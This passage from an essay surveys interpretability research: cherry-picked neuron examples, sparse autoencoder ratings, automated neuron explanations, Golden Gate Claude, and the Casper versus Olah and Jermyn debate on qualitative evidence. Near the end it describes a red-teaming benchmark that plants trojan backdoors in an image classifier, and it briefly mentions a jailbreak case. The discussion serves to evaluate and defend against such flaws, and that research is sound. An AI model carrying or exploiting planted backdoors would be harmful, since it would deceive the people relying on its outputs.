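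Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, offer some support for Linsefors's side. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in the same Llama model fires on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs look as unrelated as cats and cars, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John". Across the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output weights are fixed, so one that packed two concepts together would tend to add both whenever it fired. The low figure is therefore evidence against packing in these neurons, though some could still be mixed. Even Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata and argue for studying neurons directly,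 concede that some are "genuinely polysemantic".

InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so Linsefors's argument doesn't directly settle what happened in the car circuit. But it means that someone can accept Cammarata's reading of that circuit and still think superposition is important in language models.

### One case and a general explanation

Olah and colleagues used the car circuit to support two claims, that superposition happens in a real network and that it explains why polysemantic neurons form. One sound example is enough to support the first claim. If Cammarata is right, the car circuit isn't a sound example, although superposition may still occur elsewhere in InceptionV1. The second claim needed evidence from many polysemantic neurons, so one circuit was too little evidence for it even if Cammarata is wrong.

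Cammarata's recollection also conflicts with the text he co-wrote. He remembers one such circuit, but *Zoom In* listed superposition among patterns that the team had seen repeatedly. His co-authors may have seen circuits that he didn't, or counted every polysemantic neuron as a case of superposition. Or the sentence may have been true only of the other patterns on the list. His recollection, seven years after the events, isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

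The circuit's influence is clearer than the motives for choosing it. Cammarata writes that the examples of polysemanticity and superposition convinced much of the field, including him. A pure car detector spread across dog neurons is memorable, and it would have been a good illustration even if the team had known of many others. Cammarata remembers no other cases, so his account gives no reason to think the team passed over duller ones to impress readers. The new readings of 4e:55 and the car circuit are also memorable, and they come from a company whose business is interpretability, so they deserve the same scrutiny.

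Olah's team had examined thousands of neurons by the time of his 2020 talk. If this was the only such circuit they had found, one sentence saying so in *Zoom In* would have helped readers judge how common superposition was and given other researchers a reason to look for another example.

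## Anthropic's self-published papers and the move to sampled evidence

Later in 2021, the year Distill closed, Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic launched the Transformer Circuits Thread on their own website. The series kept Distill's long interactive articles and frequent use of case studies. By 2023, it also included ratings of features and neurons that the researchers hadn't hand-picked, with the results reported in the body of the paper.

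### Distill's format without the journal

The researchers wanted to reverse-engineer transformers into programs that people could understand, and said the Distill thread had inspired them. *Transformer Circuits*, a forum post announcing the launch, praised the unusual format, in which the first paper came with YouTube videos. Shan Carter, Distill's other founder, also joined Anthropic and was managing the interpretability team by 2023.

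The team replaced journal review with invited comments. For *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), it asked outside researchers with whom it had already discussed early results, citing Distill's discussion articles as a model. It published a comment from Neel Nanda, who had trained a sparse autoencoder on a different small model. Nanda found that the core results held up and that a significant fraction of the features made sense. But more than half of the features belonged to a cluster that almost never fired, and he couldn't interpret the direction they shared. An independent replication is more than most journal reviewers provide, but the team had chosen whom to ask, and Nanda had co-written the thread's first paper.

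Having its own site also lets the team publish small results. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the April issue of its monthly notes, asks readers to treat the contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". Some items are minor points that the team never expected to write up. In one, Olah and three colleagues proposed a new way to train sparse autoencoders, tried it briefly, and reported that the features looked about as good as the usual ones. That result was too small to justify spending 100 hours on a Distill article. In another, Tom Henighan compared superposition to caloric, a fluid that scientists once used to explain heat. Caloric theory was wrong but still led to lasting discoveries about engines, and Henighan wrote that superposition might well be disproven too. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) repeats the request and describes a failed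 jailbreak, as a follow-up to a case from a major paper published the previous month.

The team also advertised jobs in the 2024 notes. It estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, including 17 on the team itself, and it had hired ten people in 2023. Attracting recruits was therefore one reward for publishing there, though the notes don't show whether this affected anyone's choice of examples.

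### Four chosen features

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 MLP neurons. They trained a sparse autoencoder to approximate the neurons' activations as a sum of directions:

activations ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₄₀₉₆d₄₀₉₆

Each d is a direction across the 512 neurons, and each f is the activation of one feature, which can't be negative. Training minimizes the following quantity:

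squared error of the approximation + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₄₀₉₆)

The second term is the penalty that keeps the features sparse. A larger λ makes them sparser but the approximation worse.

The team closely examined four features that respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing binary data as text). The team wrote that the features "are cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". A short program can recognize Arabic letters, but one that recognizes text about fantasy games would be hard to write. The curve detectors were also easier to analyze for this reason.

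Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fires. That share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when it is strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a very similar feature, with an activation correlation of 0.91 between the two. No single neuron was equivalent to the feature, and the closest match responded to a mixture of languages in which Arabic was only a small fraction.

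The base64 feature matched its label less closely, and its correlation with the program's output was only 0.38. The team attributed this mainly to the program also counting other strings, such as hexadecimal numbers, as base64. Cammarata had likewise attributed some of the curve detector's apparent mistakes to his own labels. The team had more support for their explanation, because they could point to a separate feature that responded to hexadecimal.

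### Rating the rest

Bricken and colleagues then asked how interpretable the features were "outside of those cherry-picked" ones. Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored a random set of features and neurons blind, using this rubric:

| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Whether the text that activates the unit fits the interpretation | 0–5 |
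| Whether the tokens it makes more likely fit | 0–3 |
| Whether any tokens that don't fit have clearly smaller effects | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14 rather than 15, because the one-point item doesn't apply when all the tokens fit.

The team thought its earlier work had focused too much on the strongest activations, which can make a polysemantic neuron look simple. It therefore divided the activation range of each feature or neuron into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, about two and a half for each.

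The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it. Since 0 is the lowest possible score, at least half of the neurons received it. The median feature interval scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

Such a large gap is unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but it rests on one person's judgement. Jermyn helped write both the rubric and the paper, and without a second rater we can't tell how much another person would have disagreed. Blinding may also have been imperfect, because someone familiar with the project could guess that an incoherent mixture was a neuron. The team also excluded 168 features that never fired in 100 million examples and 292 that fired less than once in a million, together 11% of the dictionary. It reported that almost none of the 292 made sense. Counting all 460 as failures would lower the features'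 scores, though probably not by enough to close the gap.

Readers can check Jermyn's ratings by drawing their own random sample of features, which a printed gallery wouldn't allow. The paper's online interface displays the features from 90 training runs and can sort them randomly, and the researchers encouraged readers to repeat the test.

Bricken and colleagues were less sure how much of the layer the features explained. When they replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's approximation, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. They advised readers to take this "with a significant grain of salt". Not all the features were interpretable, and in an appendix, they describe percentages calculated this way as overestimates.

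### Explaining every neuron in GPT-2 XL

One person can rate 162 units by hand but not hundreds of thousands. Earlier in 2023, OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every one of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a university course page, describes the procedure:

1. Run 50,000 pieces of text through GPT-2 XL and find the 20 that activate the neuron most.
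2. Show these to GPT-4, along with the activation on each token, and ask for a short explanation.
3. Give only the explanation to a second copy of GPT-4, which predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some test passages.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the explanation's score.

A perfect prediction scores 1 and a useless one scores around 0. In layer 10, the average was 0.147.

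OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. A later audit found about 1,700, or 0.6% of all the neurons. Cammarata, who started the project, recalled in 2026 that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable "by our most generous measure", which would be roughly 5,200.

OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". It also reported that it had found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 didn't understand, and that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. A low score could therefore mean either that a neuron had no clear explanation or that GPT-4 had failed to find it. People may have been able to explain more than the 1.7% of neurons that this method could explain.

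High scores were unreliable too. The audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), tested a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 best-explained neurons. For each neuron, the auditors had another language model list words and phrases that matched the explanation, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for what made it fire. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the items that matched their explanations, and the explanations covered only 50% of the items that made the neurons fire. For example, the neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday" in the test sentences, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

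Huang and colleagues showed how a wrong explanation can score well. OpenAI calculated each score from ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the explanation can get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

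The auditors also tested whether the model used the neurons as described. For example, GPT-2 XL might correctly complete "The year after 2023 is". If one neuron carried the year, replacing its activation with the one from a prompt about a different year should change the answer to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played such a role. This test is demanding for a single neuron because a network may spread the year across many neurons, which Huang and colleagues thought likely.

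They could run this audit because OpenAI had released all the explanations, including the bad ones. If it had published only a dozen good ones, outsiders could not have sampled from the full set.

### A scrambled model that scored higher

Bricken and colleagues adapted OpenAI's method for their features, using Claude to write the explanations and predict the activations. They thought OpenAI's mix of top and random passages mainly tested whether a model could distinguish a strong activation from none, so they included passages from the whole activation range. Features again scored well above neurons.

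As a control, they also shuffled the entries within each of the transformer's weight matrices, destroying any structure it had learned, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the scrambled model. The scrambled model's features had a higher median automated score than the real model's.

Many of the scrambled model's features fired on a single token regardless of context. A feature that fires on every "span" is very easy to explain and predict, but it reflects the text rather than anything the model has learned. Among features that weren't tied to a single token, those from the real model scored higher. The human ratings also favoured the real model, partly because the rubric gave points for sensible effects on the output, which a scrambled model's features don't have.

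The automated score therefore measures how easy a feature is to describe, not how much it reveals about the model. Bricken and colleagues put the comparison of scores in an appendix, while the main text describes the scrambled model's features and concludes that training creates richer structure than the data alone would.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

In May 2024, Anthropic published a paper on features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* explains that the researchers had found millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They turned this feature up, and in the same week as the paper, Anthropic let the public try the altered model online for 24 hours.

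The bridge then appeared in answers to almost any question. When the blogger Simon Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate". In *Golden Gate Claude* (Willison, 2024), he called the demonstration "absurdly fun and weird".

The demonstration was better than a picture of a neuron as evidence that one feature affects what a model writes. Anyone could try it on a question that Anthropic hadn't chosen and see the effect on the model's output. But Anthropic had selected this feature out of millions for the public to try, and had set it artificially high. As with feature visualizations, behaviour at an extreme may be a poor guide to what the feature does in ordinary use.

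### A quarter of the prompts

The next major study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), returned to case studies, this time with a success rate. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered particular prompts. They built a replacement model in which 30 million features replaced the MLP neurons. For each prompt, they graphed the active features and their influence on each other, and grouped related features by hand. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes and evaluates the method.

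In one example, the team asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first worked out "Texas" and then "Austin", while also using a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test this, the team suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento".

In another case, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Changing these features at the line break affected the last word, but changing them elsewhere did not. The team concluded that the model had planned its rhyme.

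Some of these tests could not have failed, because the team's method of intervening holds certain activations fixed, which guarantees that some effects on other features match the graph. The researchers explained this and gave more weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch to "Sacramento", which the graph doesn't guarantee.

Before presenting any case study, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their graphs had given them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they had tried. They described the highlighted examples as successes and existence proofs, and as "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools. Even in the successful cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Like Olah and Jermyn in 2024, they defended qualitative work as the right approach for a pre-paradigmatic field.

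The early galleries lacked this kind of information. At a success rate of one in four, finding a dozen good cases would take about 48 attempts, not hundreds. The researchers also reported the rate in their introduction, where readers were likely to see it.

However, the one-quarter figure is much rougher than the ratings in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The team said it was difficult to quantify precisely. The paper's introduction doesn't give the number of prompts, and the researchers judged what was "satisfying" themselves, with no rubric or blinding. They also chose the prompts, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the method would work on the questions people ask Claude.

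In a side note to the poem study, the team reports finding features for planned words in about half of the poems it investigated. In the other half, the researchers couldn't tell whether the tools had missed the features or the model wasn't planning. "Claude plans its rhymes" is easier to remember, but it is a broader claim than their findings support.

### What readers remembered

General readers seem to remember the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. When Willison introduced the 2025 papers in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Willison, 2025), he described them as a follow-up to the research behind "the delightful Golden Gate Claude". In an explanation of sparse autoencoders, another blogger, Sean Goedecke, named the same demonstration as the best example of changing a model's behaviour through its features. Two bloggers are a tiny sample, and the demonstration was always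 likely to be better known than a rating of 162 units because Anthropic had designed it for the public.

The sampled results did reach people who follow the research closely. Cammarata cited the median neuron's score of 0 out of 14 in the same essay where he recalled the 1.7%. Atkinson and Feucht, teaching OpenAI's project to students, reported that the scores were "quite low" and fell further in deeper layers. Their page is part of the same Bau Lab course that introduces the CLIP article through its Spider-Man neuron. The course may present the two projects differently because OpenAI's main result was a set of scores and the project had not promoted any single neuron.

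Public summaries also changed. OpenAI's 2021 announcement about CLIP had omitted the sample of 50 neurons. Its 2023 announcement included the poor scores, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* reported both the total number of neurons and the roughly 1,000 with good explanations. Anthropic's short summary of its 2023 paper, which a forum reposted as *Towards Monosemanticity*, mentions the blinded rating. It also opens with the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, an example that was by then six years old.

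Sampled results can also mislead readers who forget what was sampled. The median score of 0 came from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, which the team had chosen because it was small and took few resources to study. Jermyn's random sample guarded against cherry-picking neurons, but it couldn't show whether neurons in larger language models were equally hard to interpret.

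## Casper's critique, and Olah and Jermyn's defence

Other researchers had been objecting to chosen examples for three years when Anthropic's researchers published ratings of random features in October 2023. Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, made the most direct attack earlier that year in a twelve-part series of forum posts. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn published the fullest defence of qualitative work a year later.

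### Warnings from Facebook and Google

In October 2020, while the Circuits thread was still running in Distill, Leavitt and Morcos, two researchers at Facebook, warned in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that interpretability relied too heavily on intuition. They thought attractive pictures made the problem worse, because a good picture gives people a feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. They wanted researchers to be more sceptical of results that felt more intuitive.

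They described three assumptions that a picture of a neuron encourages: that the picture is representative of what the neuron does, that the neuron handles a distinct part of the network's job, and that the neuron is representative of the network. Studying a random sample of neurons would help with only the last assumption. The picture could still be unrepresentative if, for instance, a neuron responded to random static, like that on an untuned television, but an optimizer searching for its ideal input produced a plain grey square.

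Their own experiments addressed the second assumption. They trained image networks with a penalty on class selectivity, which is how much a neuron's response varies between classes of object. The networks largely didn't need class selectivity, and reducing it sometimes improved their performance. This result has little bearing on curve detectors, which respond to curves in many classes of object, but it suggests that the neurons that are easiest to label may not be the most important ones.

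Leavitt and Morcos considered merely showing that something exists a weak result. Their example of a stronger hypothesis happens to involve curves. If a network relies on individual curve-selective neurons, removing them should reduce its accuracy on round objects, and removing the most selective ones should reduce it most. If it relies on directions spread across many neurons, removing such a direction should reduce accuracy more than removing individual neurons does. None of the seven arguments for the curve detectors in *Zoom In* measured an effect on accuracy.

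Six months later, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reported a problem that random sampling doesn't solve. The Google team studied BERT, a language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers in its final layer. They treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about what songs meant, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who saw only one of these sets would probably have felt sure what the neuron represented.

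The researchers then picked 25 neurons and 33 directions (arbitrary combinations of neurons) at random. Two annotators looked at ten sentences at a time and noted any pattern, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random set.

| Ten sentences shown | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
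| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were far too common to be due to chance, but random directions had them as often as neurons did, so they weren't good evidence that BERT used a particular neuron to represent a particular concept. Across the team's four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues gave three reasons. Each dataset covers a narrow part of English, so the top sentences from different datasets come from different regions of BERT's space. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours that share a topic. And people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One annotator recorded 1.6 patterns per direction, while another recorded 0.56.

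Some of the meanings were real, though. The team checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Most of these trends didn't hold across all four datasets, but 1.9% of pairs did show one in all four, which is still much more than chance would produce.

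If the BERT team had used only one dataset, they could have reported that about 80% of a random sample of neurons were interpretable. That is close to the 76% Goh and colleagues reported for 50 neurons in CLIP. The CLIP team also used feature visualization and worked with images, so the same illusion may not affect their figure. But the BERT experiment shows that blinded ratings of randomly chosen neurons can mislead if all the examples come from one source.

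### Casper's case

Casper had already raised the problem in *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a review he co-wrote of more than 300 works on the insides of neural networks. He and his co-authors wrote that "Cherry-picking is harmful and pervasive". They recommended testing methods on neurons and tasks chosen at random, or by an adversary trying to make the method fail. They also said that researchers should acknowledge when a method works only in limited cases. They didn't count how many of the works cherry-picked, so "pervasive" is the judgement of four people who had read widely in the field.

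In 2023 Casper applied this criticism to research from Distill or inspired by it. He objected that some papers built their whole argument from a series of chosen examples. He accepted the use of a few illustrative examples, and admitted to putting the rosiest ones in the first figure of his own papers. He wrote that *Zoom In* picked a few circuits out of a very large number of possible ones, presented them as coherent, and did not correct for how many hypotheses the team could have tested. He considered it unacceptable to pick neurons and weights that seem to fit together and build a story around them in work that its supporters promoted as a way to keep real people safe.

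Testing many hypotheses without a correction is a standard problem in statistics. Suppose a researcher examines 10,000 neurons using a test that a meaningless neuron passes by luck one time in 1,000. About ten meaningless neurons will pass, nearly enough for a gallery of a dozen. To keep the chance of any false result below 5%, the researcher needs a test that a meaningless neuron passes at most one time in 200,000. The number of possible circuits is much larger, since there are about 167 billion ways to choose three neurons from 10,000.

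A formal correction would have been difficult in 2020, because nobody knew how often a meaningless circuit would look convincing. But the team could have answered much of Casper's critique by reporting how many circuits they had examined and how many made no sense.

Casper also thought the tasks were too easy. He argued that people use neural networks for problems they can't solve by writing a program, yet researchers kept studying tasks whose algorithms a person could easily guess. The papers didn't explain why they had chosen those tasks, so the results could have benefited from p-hacking (trying many analyses and reporting the ones that work). The studies also required huge amounts of expert labour, and after several years they had not given engineers competitive tools for finding or fixing faults.

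Casper's argument about incentives is the most relevant to the early case studies. If a field accepts cherry-picking, he wrote, it will tend to develop methods with an impressive best case instead of a good average or worst case. In an invented example, method A scores 10 out of 10 on 5% of circuits and 1 on the rest, for an average of 1.45, while method B scores 6 on every circuit. One team tries A on 40 circuits, another tries B on 40, and each publishes its best result. The team using A has an 87% chance of publishing a 10, while the team using B publishes a 6. Readers will probably prefer A, but B would be much better for checking a model for hidden dangers.

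Casper's argument is a plausible account of what galleries would reward, but he didn't show that the field had made such a choice or how far galleries had changed the research. At least one later decision seems to have been the opposite, since Anthropic based its case for studying sparse autoencoder features partly on ratings of random features and neurons.

Casper wrote that this line of research had been foundational to his own thinking, that exploratory work should continue, and that all the papers he discussed made fairly compelling cases for their explanations. He considered two studies so thorough that they left little room for doubt: the work on curve detectors, and a 2023 study by Neel Nanda and colleagues of a network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Olah and Nanda had both discussed the post with him beforehand, and Nanda had corrected a mistake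 in a draft.

Casper wanted a different balance between basic research and practical application. In a May 2023 interview with the researcher Daniel Filan, he agreed that the field might still be partly pre-paradigmatic and said he would never argue that basic discoveries were useless. But he thought most interpretability work in AI safety aimed at basic understanding, and that it was hard to tell whether such work was succeeding until someone applied it. He thought benchmarks and practical uses would give a clearer, though imperfect, signal.

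One reader of his posts objected that a deep understanding of small mechanisms can pay off unpredictably, and that many toy problems in science have led to useful theories. Casper found this plausible but vague, and replied that after six years the circuits agenda showed no clear trend towards competitive engineering work. This is a fair reason to be disappointed, though six years is short compared with the scientific histories Olah likes to cite.

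### A metric that pointed the wrong way

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Anthropic, March 2024), Olah and Jermyn argued that the usual remedy of adding more quantitative measurements could make things worse. Most researchers train in mature fields with well-understood measurements, but Olah and Jermyn wrote that interpretability has none, and that even the idea that a model consists of features is open to debate.

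Olah and Jermyn pointed to Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look completely different when plotted. A summary number always leaves out most of the data, so researchers have to know what they can safely ignore. In a mature field there may be only two serious hypotheses, and researchers can use one well-chosen number to decide between them, but in a young field they may not have thought of the right hypothesis yet. Nineteenth-century physicists trying to explain the Sun's energy could not have considered nuclear reactions, however carefully they measured.

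Olah and Jermyn were especially critical of papers that define a metric, claim that it corresponds to some interesting property, and then measure the metric rigorously. They compared this to cargo-cult science, the physicist Richard Feynman's term for work that imitates the outward form of science. A metric can be measured precisely, with small error bars, and still not correspond to the property of interest.

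The best example came from their own team. The usual sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder has a side effect called shrinkage: because strong activations cost more, the autoencoder learns to understate them. Jermyn and three colleagues tried a penalty that levels off instead. For a feature with activation f, it is:

penalty = (A/B) × tanh(B × f)

The function tanh rises steadily near zero and then flattens out at 1. A and B are constants that set how steeply the penalty rises and where it levels off. If both are 1, the penalties compare as follows:

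| Activation | Usual penalty | Tanh penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 |

The new penalty still discourages weak activations but barely shrinks strong ones. The team judged the results by how few features were active at once and how well the language model still predicted text when using the autoencoder's approximation. According to Anthropic's monthly notes for February 2024, the new autoencoders offered a better combination of the two, often by a wide margin.

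Then the researchers looked at the features and found them much harder to interpret. Many fired far too often, some on more than 10% of inputs. The team tried a wide range of values for A and B and several changes to the autoencoder's design, but couldn't fix the problem and put the idea aside.

This is strong evidence for Olah and Jermyn's warning. Both metrics were sensible, but they favoured the new method, and a leaderboard based on them would have ranked the worse autoencoders first. But it is poor evidence for relying on chosen examples. The researchers discovered the problem by inspecting the features they had, and looking at only the twelve best might well have concealed it. A blinded rating of random features, like the one Jermyn had carried out the year before, would probably have revealed it too, and would have produced a number. This case supports checking metrics against ordinary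 individual cases, which is compatible with most of what Casper wanted.

The team also continued to work on metrics. A later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread acknowledged that there was no gold standard for judging a sparse autoencoder, and used the training objective as "a useful proxy". By August 2024, Anthropic's researchers were developing evaluations of interpretability. This fits the essay's view that measurements should develop from qualitative work and that researchers should be sceptical of them at first.

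Olah and Jermyn also made a claim about incentives that is nearly the opposite of Casper's. They suggested that summary statistics are popular partly because they are easy to defend. A researcher who presents data in a familiar format is, at worst, still recognizably doing science, whereas one who presents a strange picture has to justify the whole approach. If Olah and Jermyn are right, conventional venues may have encouraged researchers to publish uninformative graphs, just as Distill's readership may have encouraged them to publish striking neurons. Both claims are plausible, but neither side measured the effect it described.

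### The signal of structure

Researchers who can't rely on statistical significance need another way to tell whether a qualitative finding is real. Olah and Jermyn proposed looking for the "signal of structure". This is a pattern too complex to be noise or an artefact of the instrument, so it must reflect something in the object of study, even if nobody yet understands what. Their examples were Robert Hooke's drawing of cells, the DeepDream pictures and the weights between curve detectors.

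Olah and Jermyn argued that such findings "hold up as notable even if they're cherry picked". Even if Hooke had put hundreds of dull specimens under his microscope without mentioning them, he would still have discovered cells. This directly answers the complaint that *Zoom In* did not correct for the number of circuits its authors could have examined.

A simplified calculation shows when the answer works. If a five-by-five grid of weights connects each neuron in one layer of 500 to each neuron in another layer of 500, there are 250,000 grids. If each weight is randomly positive or negative, a grid has about a 1 in 34 million chance of matching any given pattern of signs. But a researcher might count any of a thousand patterns as meaningful, such as curves and lines at various angles. About seven grids would then look meaningful by chance, and a paper that showed only those seven would be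 worthless.

Now suppose the researcher finds ten early curve detectors and ten later ones, and all 100 grids of weights between them have the pattern expected from their orientations. The researcher could have cherry-picked the 20 neurons in about 10⁴¹ ways, but the chance of 100 random grids all matching is less than 1 in 10⁷⁵², so cherry-picking could not explain the result. Real weights aren't independent like coin flips, because training tends to make neighbouring weights similar, and real grids match their patterns only roughly. But the gap between the two numbers is so large that neither point is likely to matter.

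The defence is therefore sound for a whole family of neurons with interlocking weights, as in the curve circuits, but weaker for a single attractive picture, because the picture's value as evidence depends heavily on how many other things the researcher could have shown.

Ruling out chance does not show where the structure came from. Olah and Jermyn raised this problem themselves when discussing saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a network to its answer. Some of these maps look highly structured but mostly reflect the original picture. Leavitt and Morcos recounted that researchers had tested a range of saliency methods by replacing the network's trained parameters with random ones, and many of the maps hardly changed. Some resembled the output of a simple edge detector. By then, people had already applied saliency maps to medical images.

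Similarly, the patterns in BERT's top sentences were real, but they came from the datasets and from the way BERT groups sentences, not from the neuron under study. Olah and Jermyn's rule covers both cases, because it requires researchers to consider every possible source of the structure. But researchers could find those sources only through control experiments, not by looking harder at the maps or the sentences. DeepDream's pictures likewise depend on the starting image and the optimization method as well as the network.

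Researchers can also be right that a structure exists and wrong about what it means. If Cammarata's new reading of the car circuit is correct, the connections that he and Olah saw in 2019 were real, but the network wasn't using them to store a car feature among dog detectors. The signal of structure would not have revealed this mistake, because researchers can recognize a pattern without understanding it.

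Finding striking structure in one network also doesn't show that such structure is common, or that other networks will be as easy to understand. Anthropic researchers tried and failed to reverse-engineer small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task might have seemed an easy next step after curve detectors, since digits consist of lines and curves. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread described the failure as part of a more general trend: researchers had made little progress on small but real networks, despite their successes with parts of InceptionV1. The note suggested that superposition might be the reason, or that small models might be "pathological in some way".

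Olah and Jermyn warned that it was "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research", and thought this was probably one reason scientists distrust it. They preferred cases in which the signal of structure agreed with other evidence. Their essay is a good defence of the claim that curve detectors exist, but it doesn't support *Zoom In*'s other claim, that the typical neuron is understandable.

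### Would a benchmark have found curve detectors?

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) offered a concrete alternative in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted twelve bugs, known as trojans, in an image classifier. For example, they taught the network to label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. An interpretability method then generated images meant to reveal what triggered the wrong label, and people tried to pick the trigger from a list of options. The researchers knew the right answers because they had planted the bugs.

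Casper reported that three of the four versions of feature visualization the team tested did poorly, and that even the better methods helped people find the trigger less than half the time on average. The team also gave 16 saliency methods the easier task of analysing pictures that already contained the trigger, and most struggled to beat a simple edge detector. If the field had run tests like these from the start, it might have lost confidence in some popular methods years earlier.

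But this benchmark wouldn't have led anyone to curve detectors. It rewards methods for revealing why a network gives a particular wrong answer, so finding ten curve detectors in an early layer would have earned no points. The designers of any benchmark have to know the right answers in advance, so benchmarks are a poor way to discover things nobody expects. The Circuits team, for example, had not anticipated the high-low frequency detectors it found in InceptionV1.

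A benchmark could have improved the search in other ways. Borowski and colleagues ran experiments in which people predicted how randomly chosen channels would respond, which was effectively a benchmark for pictures of neurons. If Olah's team had run these experiments in 2017, they would probably have put more photographs in their figures, and could still have found the curve detectors.

The choice of metric also gives its designers a lot of influence. Casper and colleagues chose triggers that members of the public would easily recognize, which makes sense for tools that help people but leaves out any flaw that is hard to describe. They noted that networks tend to learn trojans particularly strongly, so the planted bugs may have been easier to find than natural ones. They also entered two new methods of their own. They explain all of this in the paper and say that the benchmark isn't a perfect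 or sufficient measure of a tool's value.

Casper had complained elsewhere that interpretability papers usually invent their own evaluations, which lets authors choose measures that favour their methods. A shared benchmark reduces this problem, but only if people who didn't invent the methods also design benchmarks. In the trojan study, the team generated 100 images for each method and trojan, then kept the ten that scored best on the method's own objective. Others could easily copy this practice of selecting examples by a stated rule that doesn't depend on which ones look good.

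Casper also tried to get researchers to explain networks trained on tasks they hadn't chosen. In his 2023 series, he published two small networks, an MNIST image classifier and a one-layer transformer, and challenged researchers to recover the program that had generated the labels. He admitted that these were still toy problems, but he thought a success would be the first mechanistic explanation of how a network solved a task that the researchers hadn't cherry-picked.

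### A field without a scoreboard

Zach Furman restated the problem in 2025, drawing on both sides. He argued that public benchmarks give research on making AI more capable an unusual advantage. Researchers can work quickly, with weak statistics, because a bad idea will fail to improve the score. Interpretability has no equivalent score for whether a network's internal workings make sense. If its researchers copy the loose habits of machine learning without the benchmarks, nothing external will catch their mistakes.

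Furman gave saliency maps, the study of individual neurons and sparse autoencoders as examples of ideas that became popular and then stalled when researchers later found problems with them. He thought this could amount to negative progress, because researchers spend their time refuting earlier results instead of building on them. He later conceded that this was perhaps a bit harsh, and that sparse autoencoders and the study of neurons might still be useful.

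He also described a study in which researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to the 6502, an old microprocessor whose workings engineers fully understand. The methods produced plausible explanations that entirely missed how the chip works. Furman advised borrowing standards from mature natural sciences such as physics or neuroscience, and asking before publication which test would reveal that a result was an illusion. Olah and Jermyn would probably agree with much of this, though the microprocessor study suggests that borrowing a mature science's methods isn't enough.

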